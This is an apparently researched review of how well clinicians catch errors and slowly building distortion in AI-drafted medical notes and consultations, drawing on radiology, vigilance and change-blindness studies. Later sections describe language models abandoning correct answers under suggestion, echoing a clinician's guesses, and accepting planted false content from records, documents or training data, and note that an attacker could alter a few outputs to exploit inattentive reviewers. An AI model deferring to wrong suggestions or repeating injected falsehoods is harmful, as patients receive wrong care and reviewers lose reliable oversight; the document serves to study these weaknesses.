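Readers in CO-OPS could also take breaks when they wanted and spend as long as they liked on a difficult image, so the results are less reassuring about clinicians who can do neither.

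### Larger declines in the laboratory

Laboratory studies of radiologists give more mixed results. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six of them, combining two similar mammography studies to give five data sets. The table shows how readers' performance changed from the beginning to the end of a session. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

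| Images | Cases per session | Sensitivity (points) | Specificity (points) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 27 | +15* | +8* | −16%* |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 | +7 | −23%* |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 | +27* | −18%* |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | +5 | No data |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41* | +3 | −9%* |

Readers sped up in every study that recorded time, as they did in CO-OPS. Specificity rose in all five data sets, though not always significantly. Sensitivity fell significantly only in the two sessions of 100 cases.

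The 41-point fall on CT scans is the most alarming result, but the experiment's design may have contributed to it. The scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so the task was more like watching a radar screen than ordinary reporting. The researchers also showed the scans in only a few different orders, so harder scans may have come late in the session by chance. Half the scans contained a nodule, which would be unusual in a clinic.

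CO-OPS is better evidence about ordinary work because it involved real patients and far more readers. The CT experiment suggests a risk in settings where a system controls the pace, such as a queue that pressures clinicians to clear each draft within a few seconds.

### Errors at the end of long shifts

There is more evidence that radiologists make mistakes at the end of a long shift. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study of 8,062 examinations that trainee radiologists interpreted during long shifts. Senior radiologists later checked the trainees' reports and found major discrepancies, meaning changes that could affect a patient's care, in about 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones.

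That hospital later cut its night shifts from 12 hours to 10. *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate* (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011) reports that the rate of major discrepancies on CT scans fell from 2.2% to 1.1%. Even in the final two hours of the shorter shifts, it was only 1.7%. Shorter shifts probably helped, although other changes at the hospital between the two periods could have contributed. The last hours of a night shift also come when people are naturally sleepy, so long hours may not be the only cause of the extra errors then.

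The largest study, *Effect of Shift Schedule and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, covers 2,922,377 examinations read by a company's remote radiologists. Reviewers recorded 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15%. These occurred on average nine hours into a shift and peaked between the 10th and 12th hours. Error counts would also peak late if radiologists read more examinations then, so the counts alone don't measure how much the risk per examination rose.

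The same study links errors to workload, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Radiologists read an average of 119 examinations on shifts with a major discrepancy, compared with 68 across all shifts. But a shift with more examinations gives a radiologist more chances to make an error. If every examination carried the same small risk, the expected average on shifts with an error would be

mean + variance ÷ mean = 67.6 + 60.24² ÷ 67.6 ≈ 121.

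That is almost exactly the reported figure, so the difference in volume is no evidence that busy shifts make radiologists less accurate on each image.

Experiments suggest that experience may protect against some effects of fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe one in which trainees' accuracy at finding lung nodules fell from 79% before a working day to 75% after it, while qualified radiologists showed no such difference. In another, radiologists and trainees read bone X-rays less accurately after a night shift, with scores falling from 0.926 to 0.806 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

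Fatigue could affect both the people who write drafts and those who check them. RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* reports that trainees' drafts differed more from the versions senior radiologists had reviewed as the day and the week went on. If AI wrote the drafts, trainees' fatigue would no longer affect them, but reviewers could still be tired when they checked them.

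### Complacency towards steady automation

In the classic complacency experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to do three tasks in a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for faults in the aircraft's systems, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The experiment did not involve long shifts.

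For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant version were substantially worse at noticing faults the routine missed. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected these misses very efficiently with either version.

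This experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem for the idea that people check accurate machines less carefully, because constant reliability impaired checking even when it was constantly low. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a later experiment that provides better evidence, in which people noticed more failures when reliability was lower. Even then, they noticed fewer than people who did the task without automation.

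It may be just as important that people did not become complacent when they had only one task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A doctor approving replies between appointments has competing tasks, while a screening reader who spends an hour only on mammograms does not. This may help explain why CO-OPS readers kept performing so well.

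Complacency doesn't necessarily involve mind wandering. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a very small experiment with 16 volunteers, mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. A busy clinician, for example, could plausibly neglect to check a reliable tool because other work seems more urgent.

### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a machine to rely on. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target.

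In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cancer cases only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer.

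The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to experts who expected to find some. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two settings also differed in other ways, including the usual pressures of a clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should care more about apparently real patients than about a test. A stricter threshold probably doesn't explain the whole result. The reported rates imply a *d*′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from other cases in the clinic, perhaps because they spent less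 time searching. With only 50 cancers, these estimates are rough.

An obvious remedy is to plant extra test cases in the workload. In the simulated screening of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, this increased both detection and false alarms.

### Why better AI could have errors that are harder to catch

As an AI system improves, clinicians see longer runs of good drafts between errors. If the experiments on rare targets and complacency apply to text, clinicians will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Researchers could test this inference by hiding the same faulty draft among five sound drafts for some clinicians and 200 for others.

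Patients could still be safer overall when errors are rarer. At the miss rates from the laboratory experiment, reviewers would let through 16 serious errors per 1,000 drafts if 10% of drafts had one, but three per 1,000 if 1% did. If clinicians already miss two thirds of errors, as physicians did in Biro's simulation, their miss rate can rise by at most half, so removing more than a third of the errors would still reduce the number that reach patients.

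As the model improves, the hospital loses some protection against the errors that remain. Review that removed 84% of errors when they were common would remove only 70% once they were rare. A hospital that tested its reviewers with an early, unreliable system could therefore overestimate how well they would catch a fault from a later update. Someone could also exploit this weakness by altering only a few of an accurate system's outputs.

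Complacency and the rarity of errors probably matter most when clinicians review AI drafts. The vigilance decrement probably matters least, because drafts stay on the screen and clinicians usually set their own pace. Fatigue is a risk at the end of a long shift, particularly for radiologists who review draft reports overnight, but it would affect their work without AI too.

There is little direct evidence for this ranking. Neither Biro's team nor Dratsch's varied how often the AI was wrong, so their results can't show whether rarer errors are harder to catch. The Swedish scribe records cover clinicians' editing over time, but not how many errors they caught.

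Gradual distortion becomes harder to catch when clinicians grow less willing to query drafts, because a stricter threshold reduces detection of small changes proportionally more than detection of obvious errors. Suppose a clinician starts by querying 10% of sound drafts but, after months of good ones, queries only 3%. If an obvious error, such as a wrong drug name, has a *d*′ (a measure of how distinguishable it is from sound text) of 3, detection would fall from 96% to 87%. If a small change, such as "3 months" to "3 to 4 months", has a *d*′ of 0.5, detection would fall from 22% to 8%.

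## Can a reviewer notice change that comes in small steps?

There appears to be no published experiment in which clinicians reviewed AI output that gradually got worse. In the reader experiments that Sánchez reviewed, individual AI prompts were wrong or missing. The best available answer therefore comes from psychological research on slow change and from a calculation. Together they suggest that a reviewer who compares each draft only with the previous one will miss most small steps. The reviewer could probably catch the accumulated change by comparing the latest draft with the original.

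AI systems get worse over time in some settings. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review, cites research by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets degraded. The review warns that this figure doesn't predict how many pathology tools will degrade. Users may not notice a decline. Sánchez cites a validation study and an audit in which nobody using a deployed model had recognised its poor or unequal performance.

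The closest experiment on AI advice tested a sudden drop in quality. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants chose moves with help from an AI adviser that became unreliable after the 20th trial. The share of good final choices fell from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five trials, then recovered to only 32.8% over the following five. The first choices participants made without help barely changed, so most of the decline came from following the advice. Only 8.3% of the 48 participants got back to at least 90% of their earlier level. People adapted slowly even to this large, abrupt change. A gradual decline would give them weaker clues, though the advice would also do less harm at first.

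### Slow changes in plain view

People can miss a large change in front of them if it happens slowly enough. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed volunteers photographs that changed smoothly over 12 seconds. In one, a chimney faded from a house. The volunteers knew something would change and were looking for it, and at the end they clicked where they thought it had happened. One group found 64% of the objects that appeared or vanished, and another found 31% of the objects that changed colour. When nine other people saw the two versions of each photograph swapped instantly, they found 97% of the objects that appeared or vanished and 92% of those that changed colour.

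Some of the correct clicks were luck. Volunteers who saw only one version and had to guess what would change were right 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours. If people who missed a gradual change guessed equally well, the share who really saw it was

(observed rate − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate),

or about 57% for objects and 14% for colours.

The instant swap is the wrong comparison for a clinician because a sudden change on a screen causes a flicker that draws the eye. A clinician who reads one note on Monday and the next on Thursday sees no flicker, even if the whole change came at once. In a test closer to the clinician's situation, Simons and colleagues showed other volunteers the original photograph for 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered version. These volunteers found 57% of the object changes and 41% of the colour changes.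 Gradual change was harder to see than a single change across a blank screen only for colours, and that difference was barely significant.

Simons and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of change differed because a half-faded chimney looks odd in itself, whereas every shade between two plausible colours is also plausible. Gradual distortion in a clinical note is more like the colour change. "Around 4 months" reads as naturally as "3 months" or "6 months", so a reviewer can't detect the change from any single version.

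The volunteers could see the changes if they were looking at the right spot, and larger changes were no easier to find. One person in a pilot study got around the problem by turning the slow change into a single large one. She studied the photograph at the start, closed her eyes until the end, and then looked for differences from what she remembered.

Later experiments have found the same blindness to slow changes, including changes in facial expressions, which people usually watch closely. But there is still little research on it. *A novel semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* contrasts this small body of work with the much larger literature on changes that coincide with an interruption.

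The task resembles clinical review only loosely, because the students searched photographs for 12 seconds, while doctors read notes over several months. Doctors' task is harder in that, unlike the students, they aren't told that something will change. But the earlier versions are usually still on file, so doctors don't have to rely on memory.

### Standards that move

A reviewer may read every draft accurately and still judge it by a standard that has shifted. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies that demonstrated such shifts. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for the others that share fell after 200 dots, eventually to 6%. As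 blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

Neither warning the students in advance nor telling them to be consistent prevented the shift. A $10 prize for the five most consistent students reduced but did not eliminate it. Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether faces looked threatening.

In the study closest to clinical review, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 written proposals for experiments. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

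This could help hospitals, because clinicians might start to query smaller problems if serious errors become rare. But gradual distortion makes questionable drafts more common, and another of the studies suggests that standards then move in the opposite direction. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. Similarly, a doctor who sees more and more letters with slightly long follow-up intervals might start to see those intervals as normal. The dot study had only 22 students, and nobody appears to have repeated it with clinical text.

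Levari's team also compared a gradual fall in blue dots with an abrupt one and found no significant difference in the students' judgements. The effect depends on how common the cases are, so a sudden software update could produce it as easily as a slow drift.

The finding about rare cases seems to contradict the evidence from radiology, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. Feedback probably explains the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online and analysed 51 people's answers. As blue dots became rare, participants called more dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the original study, but fewer when they were told after each answer whether they were right. Their ability to tell the colours apart (*d*′) hardly changed in either case, so only their threshold for calling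 a dot blue had moved.

A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results when people received feedback. In the version without feedback, the original effect appeared only among people who did that version first. Those who had just received feedback kept the stricter threshold they had learned. According to Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism*, other psychologists have found the original effect in judgments of body size, where a surplus of thin bodies changes what women judge to be a normal weight.

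A doctor who queries a sound draft and checks the record learns within minutes that the query was unnecessary, but one who approves a faulty draft may never find out. This uneven feedback would probably teach doctors to query less over time, because they learn about their needless queries more often than about the errors they miss. Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every answer or on none, so they did not test the effect of uneven feedback.

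There is also evidence that people's standards shift when they judge AI text. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses 1,260,967 votes from people who compared answers without knowing which models had written them. The models stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024, but the voters became harsher. Stricter reviewers are safer for a hospital than more lenient ones, but a rise in complaints about AI drafts wouldn't show whether the software had got worse or the staff had become stricter. A steady rate of complaints could also hide worse drafts if reviewers had become more lenient.

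### Slowly inflated estimates

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) describes the experiment that most resembles clinical review, but its results are unreliable, and one of the two researchers has withdrawn support for them.

In the first of four studies, 76 people checked estimates of the money in photographs of a jar of pennies. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by roughly 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. The reported approval rate was 52% after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump.

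Participants had a reason to approve high estimates, because they earned 4% of any estimate they accepted and faced only a 10% chance of a check. In the fourth study, Gino and Bazerman instead paid 65 people $1 for each correct judgement. The reported approval rates were lower, but participants still approved more often after a gradual rise (19%) than after a jump (3%). In another study, participants made their own estimates after seeing the inflated ones. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others, perhaps because the inflated figures had changed their idea of what $10 looked like.

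Max Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one representative study, and it did not confirm the result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, that "I have lost faith in the paper's claims". He also said he had never had the raw data and that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. In *Clusterfake*, the research blog Data Colada alleged data fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. Gino has denied wrongdoing. The failed replication alone is reason enough not to use the 52% and 24% figures as evidence about clinicians.

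The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes work by Welsh and colleagues in which the reward for solving mathematics problems grew either gradually or abruptly. The researchers studied whether people would cheat for their own gain, so the work doesn't show whether someone checking another person's work would notice it getting worse.

The jar experiment's design would still suit a clinical study. Researchers could show two groups of doctors the same distorted final note, with the source records available. Before that, one group would review a run of accurate notes, and the other would review notes that gradually approached the distorted version. Any difference in how often the groups caught the problem would then come from the notes they had seen before.

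### Ten small steps, calculated

Until someone runs that study, a calculation can show how much detection depends on the comparison a reviewer makes. The calculation assumes a small change of the kind described earlier, with a *d*′ of 0.5.

Suppose an AI draft goes through ten revisions, and each moves its meaning in the same direction. A reviewer's impression of how much has changed is never exact. Call the typical size of that inexactness the reviewer's noise (strictly, the standard deviation of the differences the reviewer perceives between versions that mean the same thing). Each revision shifts the draft by half that amount. The reviewer flags a draft when the perceived change exceeds a threshold, set so that 5% of sound drafts exceed it by chance. On a normal curve, this threshold is 1.645 times the noise. The chance of a flag is then

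P(flag) = Φ(shift ÷ noise − 1.645),

where Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. For a single step, this is Φ(0.5 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.145), or about 13%.

If the reviewer always compares a draft with the previous one, the chance stays at 13% however far the text has moved. If the reviewer compares it with the original, the shift grows with every step:

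| Step | Total shift ÷ noise | Flagged against the previous draft | Flagged against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 13% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 13% | 44% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 13% | 80% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 13% | 97% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 13% | Almost 100% |

Ten reviews, each comparing a draft with the previous one, offer less protection than they may seem to. If the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.874¹⁰, or about 74%. But if all ten drafts were sound, the chance would still be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

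These false alarms matter because most patients' notes are presumably not being distorted. Suppose ten out of 1,000 series of ten drafts are distorted. Comparing each draft with the previous one would flag about seven of the distorted series and 397 of the 990 others, so only about one flagged series in 55 would be distorted. Comparing only the tenth draft with the original would flag all ten distorted series and about 50 others, so one flagged series in six would be distorted. Clinicians who find nothing wrong 54 times out of 55 will probably stop looking carefully.

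The gap between the two methods is even wider if both must produce the same number of false alarms. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over all ten reviews, a reviewer who uses the previous draft must raise the threshold from 1.645 to about 2.57. This lowers the chance of catching the distortion at any point from 74% to about 18%.

Comparing each version with the original helps a reviewer more than reading more carefully. A reviewer who read carefully enough to halve the noise would flag 26% of the single steps instead of 13%. An ordinary reviewer who compared each version with the original would flag the change 26% of the time at step two and 80% at step five. This may be why effort and incentives made so little difference in Levari's studies, since the students had no fixed example of blue to check against.

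### When the calculation is too optimistic

These numbers depend on the assumptions that the steps are equal and all point the same way, the noise follows a normal curve, and one review doesn't affect the next. The reviewer also has to compare the right part of the text, and a doctor who opens the original report to check the nodule's size may not look at the follow-up interval. Nobody has measured this noise in clinicians reading AI drafts, so the step size of half the noise is only illustrative.

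The assumption that noise stays the same at every step does the most to favour comparison with the original note. In a real record, though, much of the text should change. The patient gets better or worse, new results arrive, and after ten visits the note may differ from the first one in many legitimate ways. A reviewer then has to find the distortion among those changes.

One way to allow for this is to treat the noise as legitimate changes that go in random directions and add up from visit to visit. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after ten steps it is about 3.2 times as large as after one. The distortion grows tenfold over those steps, from 0.5 to 5, but ends up only 1.58 times as large as the typical noise. The chance of flagging it at step ten falls from almost 100% to about 47%, which is still well above the 18% from comparing successive drafts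 with the same overall false-alarm rate.

Checking against the original therefore works best for content that should not change without a recorded reason, such as an allergy, a recommended scan interval or an old test result, and less well for a description of how the patient feels today. In the nodule example, anyone who compared the final note with the first radiology report would see that the scan interval had changed from three months to twelve. They would still have to find out whether a later scan had justified the change.

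### What makes a baseline fixed

A baseline is useful only if someone recorded it before the distortion began, and that may have to be early. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in long dialogues with language models, accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, before any automatic detector had collected a period of normal performance to use as a reference. A detector that used those turns as its reference would have classified the reduced accuracy as normal.

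The output's apparent quality was a poor warning of falling accuracy. In one set of 100-turn dialogues, a measure of consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only long after most of the accuracy had been lost, and it rose during part of the early decline. A clinician who judged a conversation by how coherent it sounded could miss the loss of accuracy.

A baseline also has to stay the same when the software changes. In *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, an interview study on AI for detecting skin cancer, AI researchers worried about performance drift, and participants proposed regular "sanity checks". One was to compare a new system's predictions with those of the previous gold standard. This works if the gold standard is a system that the hospital keeps for reference. But if "previous" means the last version, each update can be slightly worse than the one before and still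 pass.

Detecting distortion across patients requires a baseline, either a fixed set of cases that the hospital reruns through the software or an agreed limit on how far the software's recommendations may move. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments choose their performance measures in advance and define the levels that trigger a warning or stop the system. Statistical charts can apply such limits continuously to a stream of outputs.

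Automatic detectors can also miss gradual change. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested detectors on simulated robots whose conditions drifted gradually. Below a certain rate of drift, the detectors never raised an alarm. At moderate rates, one type of robot fell over within about 30 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data to respond. That robot was unstable and fell about half the time even with almost no drift, so the timing may not apply elsewhere, but the general problem does. Even a check that isn't subject to fatigue can fail if it comes too late or tolerates each small change.

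### One reviewer or several

Rotating reviewers could make gradual distortion easier or harder to catch. The 74% in the calculation assumes that ten reviews are independent, which is more plausible with ten people than with one. A doctor who considers "around 4 months" equivalent to "3 months" on Monday will probably still think so on Friday. If one reviewer's judgement were identical every time, the chance of a flag would stay at 13% even after ten reviews. A new reviewer also hasn't spent months getting used to the distorted drafts.

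But a new reviewer hasn't seen the early versions. A family doctor who has followed the nodule from the start might recall that the scan was due in the spring. A colleague who takes over once the interval has become "at least 6 months" will probably treat that as the starting point, so each change of reviewer makes the earlier distortion harder to notice.

Rotation also makes trends harder to see in a hospital's own figures, because reviewers differ in strictness. If a strict reviewer flags 12% of drafts in March and a lenient one flags 6% in April, the drafts may have got worse even though the share flagged fell. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which tracks the performance of AI agents in recorded interviews, adjusts for each reviewer's estimated strictness. After this adjustment, only one of nine kinds of fault, problems with the structure of the conversation, showed a trend that remained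 statistically significant under the strictest correction.

This adjustment works only if reviewers' work periods overlap. If one person reviews every draft in March and another reviews every draft in April, no analysis of their scores can separate a change in the software from a change of reviewer. A hospital could avoid this by having both people score some of the same drafts.

For a single patient's record, a fixed baseline solves most of the problem caused by rotating doctors. A doctor new to the case can't remember what the first report recommended, but can open it and see that the recommendation was three months.

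## Does physician review catch distortion that builds up in an AI consultation?

There is no good evidence that physician review catches this kind of distortion. In Google's simulated AI consultations, which doctors reviewed afterwards, the doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in four of 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The researchers describe no planted errors, so nobody knows what share of distortions the doctors would have caught.

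Distortion has more opportunity to build up in an AI consultation than in a scribe's note, because the AI chooses the interview questions and an early mistake can change what the patient gets to say. A scribe drafts from a conversation that a doctor has already led.

### When an early mistake becomes a premise

A language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If its second reply wrongly attributes a patient's cough to an allergy, that conclusion is part of the text it uses to write the third. The text may not mark the conclusion as less reliable than the patient's own words.

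In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) measured how often one wrong answer follows another. They took 238 conversations from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients' questions. They asked five models the patient's questions from each conversation in order, and each model saw its own earlier answers. GPT-4o then graded every answer against the physician's.

Depending on the model, 35% to 44% of answers that followed a wrong answer were also wrong, compared with 6% to 22% of those that followed a correct one. The gap was widest for GPT-5, the strongest model, which was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% after a correct one.

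This could mean that errors spread, or that some conversations are harder than others. A model that gets one question about a rare disease wrong may well get the next one wrong even in a new conversation. To separate the two explanations, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians' and asked the follow-up questions again. If the models' earlier mistakes had been lowering their later scores, those scores should have risen. Instead, GPT-5's average score on the third question fell from 59.0 to 50.0 out of 100. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved significantly, from 47.3 to 50.8. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores fall over a conversation mainly because follow-up questions are harder.

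Errors may still spread in the conversations that go wrong. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to only 11.3% of questions, so the physicians' text mostly replaced answers that were at least partly right. The average could hide any benefit from replacing the wrong ones. A better test would rerun only the conversations in which the model had already made a mistake.

Models also tend to settle on a diagnosis too early. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on MINT, a benchmark of 1,035 written cases split into pieces and given to the models one piece at a time. In one version, the models saw the diagnostic question at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information, but more than 55% of answers still came within the first two turns. On cases from a US licensing exam, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time, compared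 with 95.5% when it saw the whole case at once. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer.

MINT also provides some of the best evidence that early mistakes need not last. The models could revise their answers as more pieces arrived, and by the end GPT-5-mini was right 94.8% of the time. Changes from wrong to right were up to 10.6 times as common as changes from right to wrong. Med42-v2-70B, a model specialised for medicine, recovered less well, going from 38.5% to 68.3%, well short of the 86.3% it scored with the whole case.

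An early mistake is probably harder to recover from in a real interview. In MINT, the model receives the rest of the evidence regardless of what it has already answered, but an AI interviewer's early guess affects which questions it asks next.

Data from real patients fit this concern. In their clinic study of AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues examined its list of possible diagnoses after each turn. AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on, whether or not the list was right, but the list improved with further questions only in the successful conversations. The researchers compare this to premature closure, a doctor's tendency to stop looking once a diagnosis seems to fit. Some patients in the unsuccessful conversations may also have had conditions that no interview could have identified.

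### Giving way to wrong suggestions

A model can also start with the right answer and abandon it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Irvine researchers who studied scribe edits, tested 17 models for this in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. They first offered each model the correct answer to a multiple-choice medical question and one wrong answer. If the model chose correctly, they suggested another wrong answer and asked it to keep its answer or switch. They continued, without ever arguing for a wrong answer, until the model switched or the wrong answers ran out.

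On the licensing exam questions, the models averaged 57.4% when they saw all the options together, but chose the correct answer and kept it to the end only 41.0% of the time. The newest model, GPT-5.2, fell only from 90.5% to 89.8%. On harder cases from the *JAMA* family of journals, GPT-4o fell from 69.2% to 52.5%.

Models were less likely to keep rejecting wrong answers in the version where no right one was available and the correct response was always "none of the above". On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 kept that answer throughout only 49.0% of the time, and GPT-4o 19.2%. The chance of accepting a wrong answer grows quickly with each suggestion, so a model that accepts one wrong suggestion in five will reject three in a row only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

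Guo and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's result as a fall of 29.5 points, but the baseline in their table is its accuracy on the ordinary questions, not how often it chose "none of the above" when given all the wrong answers together. The true size of the fall is therefore uncertain.

Some of the most extreme results may not reflect persuasion. On four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Qwen-3 32B kept the right answer to the end 13.4% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from a coin flip at each of the three turns. It may therefore have been answering almost at random in the stick-or-switch format, although it scored 70.3% when it saw all four options together.

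Patients do suggest causes for their symptoms. Someone with stomach pain might ask whether it could be the gallbladder, then an ulcer, then something they ate. A doctor could see the AI system change its assessment after each question by reading the whole chat, but not by reading only the final assessment.

### A doctor's own guess, returned as agreement

Doctors who discuss a case with an AI system can introduce the distortion themselves. Suppose a doctor types that a patient probably has pneumonia and asks for an independent opinion. If the model then ranks pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis, it may only be repeating the doctor's suggestion, and the doctor may mistake that for a second opinion.

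Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first with the case alone and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps added. Although they told the models to do their own analysis, at least three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's in 65.8% of runs without the list and 93.5% with it. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

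Whether this helped depended on the clinician. With an expert's list, which included the right diagnosis, the models named that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, presumably in part because they copied it. With a misleading list that left out the right diagnosis, they named it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

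The misleading lists also recommended harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 11.1%. In a further test, telling three models that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading lists. Lopez and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that clinicians may find it hard to notice when a model repeats their own ideas back to them.

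Guo's results allow a rough estimate of how much a model's agreement is worth. After a model had answered "none of the above", the researchers suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Call the share of correct suggestions it adopted *r* and the share of wrong ones *w*. If a doctor's guess has an even chance of being right, then once the model agrees, the chance rises to

*r* ÷ (*r* + *w*).

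On the *JAMA* cases, this gives:

| Model | Wrong suggestions adopted (*w*) | Correct suggestions adopted (*r*) | Chance the guess is right after the model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.1% | 92.9% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 94.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.7% | 93.4% | 61% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 47.2% | 47.2% | 50% |

GPT-4o's agreement is weak evidence that a doctor's guess is right, because it would also have agreed with more than half of the wrong guesses. Qwen-3's agreement provides no evidence. A doctor's wrong guesses are probably more plausible than the wrong options in a quiz, so agreement may be weaker evidence in practice than the table suggests. Newer models may do better than any of these.

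### Does drift keep growing?

Drift can level off instead of growing with every turn. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) studied three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in conversations of about ten turns or fewer. In one task, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. In another, they had to keep to a writing style while the instructions increasingly conflicted with it. At each turn, the researchers measured how far a model's probabilities for its next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model.

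They described the change from one turn to the next as

change in drift = *a* + *b* × current drift.

If *b* is negative, drift grows when it is low and shrinks when it is high, so it settles around −*a*/*b*. For the smallest Llama model, the estimated settling level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers restated the customer's goal twice during the conversation.

A negative *b* is weak evidence on its own, because random variation around any level also produces one. An unusually high reading is normally followed by a lower one. The measured drift also stayed within a narrow band from the early turns to the late ones, which is more convincing.

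These results are only mildly reassuring about medical interviews. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model it was judging, so if a false statement had entered the history, both models would have worked from it and the measure might have shown no drift. A stable error can also be harmful. If "chest tightness" becomes "breathlessness" in the third turn and stays that way, the drift has levelled off, but the doctor still gets the wrong symptom.

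### False content introduced on purpose

All of this can happen by accident, but someone could also exploit the same weaknesses to distort a consultation deliberately. False text in a model's training data could affect its answers to many patients. A false entry in one patient's record would affect only consultations that use that record, but the AI system might repeat it as established history. False claims can also reach a model through a document it consults or a user's message, and they may be more effective if they are written in a confident clinical style.

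In a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai examined the effect of style on whether language models accept false medical claims. They added false recommendations to real hospital discharge notes and collected health myths from social media. The models accepted the false recommendations nearly half the time, but the myths only about one time in ten. The claims themselves also differed, so style may not explain the whole gap. A made-up recommendation in an otherwise accurate note may be more believable than a popular myth.

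Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which models went along with false medical information up to 100% of the time when users insisted it was accurate.

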